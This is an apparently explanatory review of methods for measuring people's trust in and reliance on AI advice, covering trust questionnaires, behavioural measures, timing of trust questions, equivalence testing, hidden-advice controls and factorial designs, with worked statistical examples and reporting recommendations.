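Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the best-known trust questionnaire in 2000. People rate its 12 statements from 1 to 7. Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) reviewed the 128 most-cited articles on the subject and found that 17 used this questionnaire, more than used any other. Researchers measured trust only once in 88 of the 128.

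Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the opposite of trust, so many researchers reverse the five distrust ratings and average all 12 ratings. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption with 1,485 Americans, who each watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system worked well and the other failed. The failing chatbot, for instance, said that 50 is bigger than 5000. The ratings fitted a model with separate trust and distrust scores much better than a model with one score. The two scores correlated at −0.70, so people who trusted a system more usually distrusted it less.

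McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two groups of statements, but caution that the negative wording of the distrust statements might be responsible. They still consider the overall average usable. For a manipulation check, reporting the trust and distrust scores separately is safer. If an explanation raised the average trust rating by 0.5 and the average distrust rating by 0.7, the combined score would not change.

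McGrath and colleagues also cut the questionnaire to three statements about whether people are confident in the AI, find it reliable and can trust it. People who read about an assistant that had served them badly rated it 2.66 on average, compared with 5.22 for one that had served them well. The short version is quick enough to use several times in a session, but it has no statements about distrust. For health advice from AI, Kopka and colleagues (2025) developed a four-item scale that covers both trust and distrust.

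Researchers often reword these questionnaires. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) surveyed 83 papers, 32 of which used questionnaires with several items. In 19 of the 32, researchers changed the wording or dropped items, and none checked that the new version still measured trust. Even replacing "system" with "AI" could matter, since labels can change people's opinions. Scharowski and colleagues made this replacement, so their results apply to the "AI" wording.

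Vereschak and colleagues also argue that trust requires vulnerability, meaning that people must have something to lose. Without it, they say, a study measures something closer to confidence. Participants in most of the maze studies earned the same whatever they answered, so "I trust the AI" may mean less from them than from a patient choosing a treatment.

### What behaviour can and cannot show

Researchers can instead record how often people follow advice, how often they switch to it, or how quickly they accept it. Vereschak and colleagues recommend calling these "trust-related behavioral measures", because people can follow advice without trusting it. For example, a patient may accept a treatment because there is no other. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted AI's competence but relied on it heavily. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only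 option".

Ratings have the opposite weakness, because they don't show what people will do. In the first two studies by McGrath and colleagues, a model that included trust scores explained over 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use an imaginary system. But people rated their trust and intentions in the same short survey, which probably made the link look stronger than it was.

The link was weaker when participants had actual advice to follow. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between people's self-rated reliance on an AI and how often they agreed with it. But the correlation was negative within each of the three explanation conditions, between −0.17 and −0.35. If these figures are right, differences between the conditions must have produced the overall positive correlation.

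Neither kind of measure alone shows whether people trust the AI at the right times. As *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) points out, a high or low trust score can't establish good judgement. Some researchers have tried to measure trust more objectively through heart rate or sweating, but the studies in Vereschak and colleagues' survey found no relationship between these signals and trust.

### When to ask about trust

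The best time to ask depends on how researchers plan to use the answer.

| When | What the answer is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the interface appears | Adjusting for differences between people | Cannot show what the interface did to trust |
| During the task | Following changes in trust | Asking may change behaviour |
| After the last case | Comparing average trust between interfaces | Recent errors and faulty memory affect it |

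Of the 55 questionnaire studies in the survey by Vereschak and colleagues, 22 asked about trust only afterwards, 3 only beforehand and 5 at both times. Another 13 asked after every case, as Srinivasan and Thomason did later. They found that higher trust after one problem was associated with more reliance on the AI in the next. The correlations between trust and switching to the AI's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95, but they were calculated from averages at each level of the trust scale, so they are weak evidence of how well one person's rating predicts that person's next decision.

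Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer people's trust from their behaviour alone, but could not reliably identify moments of low or high trust. Researchers who want to follow trust during a task therefore still have to ask participants about it.

Asking participants about trust can affect their later answers. *CRiDiT* (2026), a system for testing how trust in a chatbot develops, includes questions before, during and after the conversation. One opening question is what would break the participant's trust, which could prompt people to look for it. Researchers can measure such effects by putting the question to only a randomly chosen half of the participants.

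### A non-significant difference does not prove equality

A small study can easily miss a large difference in trust, yet researchers sometimes conclude that trust was equal because they found no significant difference. In the diabetes experiment by Chen and colleagues, 18 people saw explanations in text, and their average trust rating fell from 5.17 to 4.89 (p = 0.37). If that p-value comes from a paired t-test, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −0.9 to 0.4, so trust may have fallen by nearly a whole point or risen a little.

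Larger studies can have the same problem if they divide people into many groups. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser. The adviser either had no AI, called on an AI, or had an AI that monitored the conversation automatically. The type of AI involvement had no significant effect on trust. But with only about 52 people for each type, a comparison of two types would miss a difference of 0.4 standard deviations about half the time.

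An equivalence test is better for showing that two groups are alike. Researchers decide how large a difference would matter, then test whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction.

Suppose 85 people see explanations and 85 do not, about as many as in each group of the first maze study. The two groups' mean trust ratings differ by 0.10 on a seven-point scale. The standard deviation of the ratings is 1.3, within the range of about 1.0 to 1.5 that McGrath and colleagues found for their short scale.

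standard error = 1.3 × √(1/85 + 1/85) ≈ 0.20

90% interval = 0.10 ± 1.65 × 0.20 ≈ −0.23 to 0.43

An ordinary test would give a p-value of about 0.6. The 90% interval lies entirely between −0.5 and 0.5, so the study rules out a gap of half a point or more. It does not rule out a gap of 0.3, because the interval extends to 0.43. Researchers use a 90% interval because the method combines two one-sided tests, one for each direction, each with a 5% error rate.

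Whether half a point of trust matters depends on the size of the effect under study. In the simple model used earlier to separate total and direct effects, overreliance rises by 60 percentage points from the bottom of the trust scale to the top. Half a point on a scale from 1 to 7 is a twelfth of that range, so it corresponds to 5 percentage points of overreliance. That would hardly matter beside the 40-point drop that highlighted paths produced in hard mazes, but it would matter a great deal in a study of a six-point effect.

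Narrower limits require many more people. If the true difference is zero, researchers need about 116 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of 0.5, and about 320 per group for a gap of 0.3.

Equal averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. For example, an explanation might make half the participants trust the AI more and the other half trust it less. Researchers can look for this by comparing the spread of trust scores in each group. They also need evidence that their questionnaire can detect changes in trust, because an insensitive one can make groups look alike even when their trust differs.

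### Advice that participants never see

Measures of reliance need a check too, because people sometimes give the same answer as the AI without being influenced by it. Researchers can measure how often this happens with a hidden-advice control, in which some people answer without seeing the AI's advice and the researchers count how many of their answers match it.

*Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) included such a control in a study of 175 adults. Participants told apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and judged which of two photographs showed more people. Each person saw the AI's recommendation for some sets of questions and not for others. For animals, answers matched the recommendation 50.7% of the time when it was hidden and 84.4% when it was visible. For crowds, the figures were 50.4% and 77.5%.

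The hidden figures are close to 50% because of the design. Each question had two options and half the recommendations were wrong, so someone who matched most of the right ones would avoid most of the wrong ones. Looking only at the wrong recommendations gives a clearer picture of overreliance:

| Task | Matched wrong advice, hidden | Matched wrong advice, visible | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 42.0% | 78.1% | 36 points |
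| Crowds | 28.6% | 64.6% | 36 points |

Visible advice raised the measured rate of overreliance by about 36 percentage points in both tasks, but without the control, people would seem to overrely much more on the AI for animals than for crowds. Because more people got the crowd questions right without advice, the same increase is a smaller share of them. If the advice never pushed anyone away from a wrong answer, it misled about 62% of those who would have been right about the animals and 50% of those who would have been right about the crowds.

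In the maze experiments, a separate group could have solved the same mazes without any AI. Researchers could then have measured how often people pick the AI's wrong exit by chance or through their own mistakes, without assuming that errors are spread evenly over the three wrong exits. They also wouldn't have needed to ask everyone for a first answer, which can change how people approach the task. But a control group gives only an average, so researchers still couldn't tell which individual answers matched the AI's by coincidence.

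### Letting trust vary

Keeping trust at one level can hide how much an interface's effect depends on trust. Srinivasan and Thomason showed some participants explanations supporting the AI's answer only when their trust was 4 or lower out of 10. When trust was that low, these participants rejected 13% to 31% fewer of the AI's correct answers than people who never saw explanations. When trust was above 8, explanations of why the AI might be wrong reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%.

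In one of the tasks, explanations that appeared every time made people with low trust reject more of the AI's correct answers. These comparisons are less reliable than comparisons of whole groups, because they select moments by how much people trusted the AI, and the explanations may already have changed that trust. They still suggest that testing at a single level of trust could give a misleading result.

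Researchers who want to allow for differences in trust can measure it before participants see different interfaces. Everyone would first practise with the same plain version and rate their trust, and a random draw would then decide who gets explanations. The analysis would use this model:

R = a + bX + cT₀ + dXT₀

R is reliance, X is 1 with an explanation and 0 without, and T₀ is a person's starting trust minus the average. The coefficient b is the explanation's effect on reliance at average starting trust, and d is how much that effect changes with each extra point of starting trust. More trusting people may also differ in other ways, such as skill, so a nonzero d doesn't prove that trust itself changes the effect.

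Adjusting for starting trust may add little precision. If starting trust has a correlation of 0.3 with reliance, the adjustment reduces the sample needed by only about 9%. Srinivasan and Thomason cite earlier studies in which people's general readiness to trust did not predict their reliance. McGrath and colleagues found that trust in an AI was mostly unrelated to how readily people trust other people, and more often related to how readily they trust machines. Questions about the particular AI, asked after participants have practised with it, would probably be even more useful.

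Researchers can also use a factorial design, which randomises two things at once. Jones et al. and Ahn et al. did this with feedback. A researcher could do the same with names, giving some people explanations from "the AI" and others explanations from "Maya". The table shows invented rates of overreliance.

| | "The AI" | "Maya" |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40% | 50% |
| Explanation | 28% | 32% |

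The explanation reduces overreliance by 12 percentage points under the plain name and 18 under the human name, for an average effect of 15 points. The 6-point difference between the two effects is called an interaction, and it shows how much the explanation's effect depends on the name.

Interactions need large samples to test because their estimates combine the noise of all four groups. Detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, and sixteen times as many if the interaction is half the size of the average effect. If individual rates of overreliance have a standard deviation of 35 points, an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point average effect requires about 170 people in total, and the same chance of detecting the 6-point interaction requires about 4,300.

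Researchers can also repeat the test at several levels of accuracy. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), researchers gave people an automated aid for a picture-memory task and assigned them to different levels of reliability. They told participants that the aid was imperfect, but not how often it was right.

Varying the AI's accuracy between groups throughout a maze test would be a problem, because 30 mazes would contain twelve errors at 60% accuracy but only three at 90%. It would be better to vary the accuracy during practice and then give everyone the same test. Some participants would then have a false impression of the AI, so researchers could compare interfaces within each group but could not fairly call participants' reliance a mistake. Vereschak and colleagues suggest that a study is more likely to measure distrust when accuracy is below about 60% to 70%. They expect this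 threshold to depend on the setting, and consider even 80% too low in medicine.

None of these designs fixes trust at a chosen level. A human name or a better record can also change behaviour in ways unrelated to trust, such as making people more polite. But if explanations reduce overreliance under several names and at several levels of accuracy, the finding is less likely to depend on one level of trust.

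### From the laboratory to ordinary use

People outside the laboratory usually know which company made their assistant, and many have used it for months. They notice some of its mistakes quickly, such as code that doesn't run, but never discover others. Users may therefore learn a lot about the AI's obvious errors and little about its subtle ones, which is different from receiving either full feedback or none.

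Most experiments are far from these conditions. In the survey by Vereschak and colleagues, 59% of studies used people with no experience of either the system or the task. More than a third of the studies lasted an hour or less, with an average of about 35 minutes spent using the system. Raees and Papangelis say in a more recent review that researchers have still done little work on how reliance develops over time.

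Ordinary users may also rely on an AI for reasons that no trust questionnaire would reveal. The students who doubted AI's mathematics still used it because it was available at night. Other users get AI advice through a professional. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the human adviser's errors reduced trust in the adviser, but trust in the AI did not rise when it corrected those errors. Researchers would learn little about either situation by testing a plain system called "the AI".

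Records of real use also have gaps. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of people's everyday conversations with language models, points out that such records show what users say next but mostly not what they believe or later decide. A user who thanks the assistant may still check its answer elsewhere. Researchers also often can't count cases of overreliance, because they don't know the right answer themselves.

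Neutral laboratory tests are still worth running because researchers know every right answer and can plant errors that would be dangerous in a real medical product. They can also repeat the test years later with the same system, whereas companies keep updating their assistants and a brand's reputation can change within months. A plain maze solver works very well for testing whether a highlighted path makes checking easier.

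Realistic tests better predict how much an explanation will help actual users. People who have relied on an assistant for a year may not read its explanations. Researchers could randomly add explanations to an assistant that people already use and follow the users for several weeks. Experts would check a sample of the answers, and users would rate their trust before the change and at intervals afterwards. This would be slow and expensive, so it makes sense to start with explanations that have already worked in the laboratory.

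### What a paper should report

A paper on how people use AI advice should include:

- the system's exact name, the wording of its outputs and the full instructions
- what participants learned about its accuracy, from stated figures, practice or feedback
- the AI's actual accuracy and the number of errors each person saw
- what participants stood to gain or lose
- every trust question, any changes to its wording and when participants answered it
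- average trust in each group, with intervals and a limit for equivalence chosen in advance
- reliance on right and wrong advice separately, and how often people gave the same answers without seeing the advice
- whether the study aimed at the total effect of the interface or its direct effect with trust held fixed
- the results of any pilot in which a name, feedback or an accuracy figure changed behaviour
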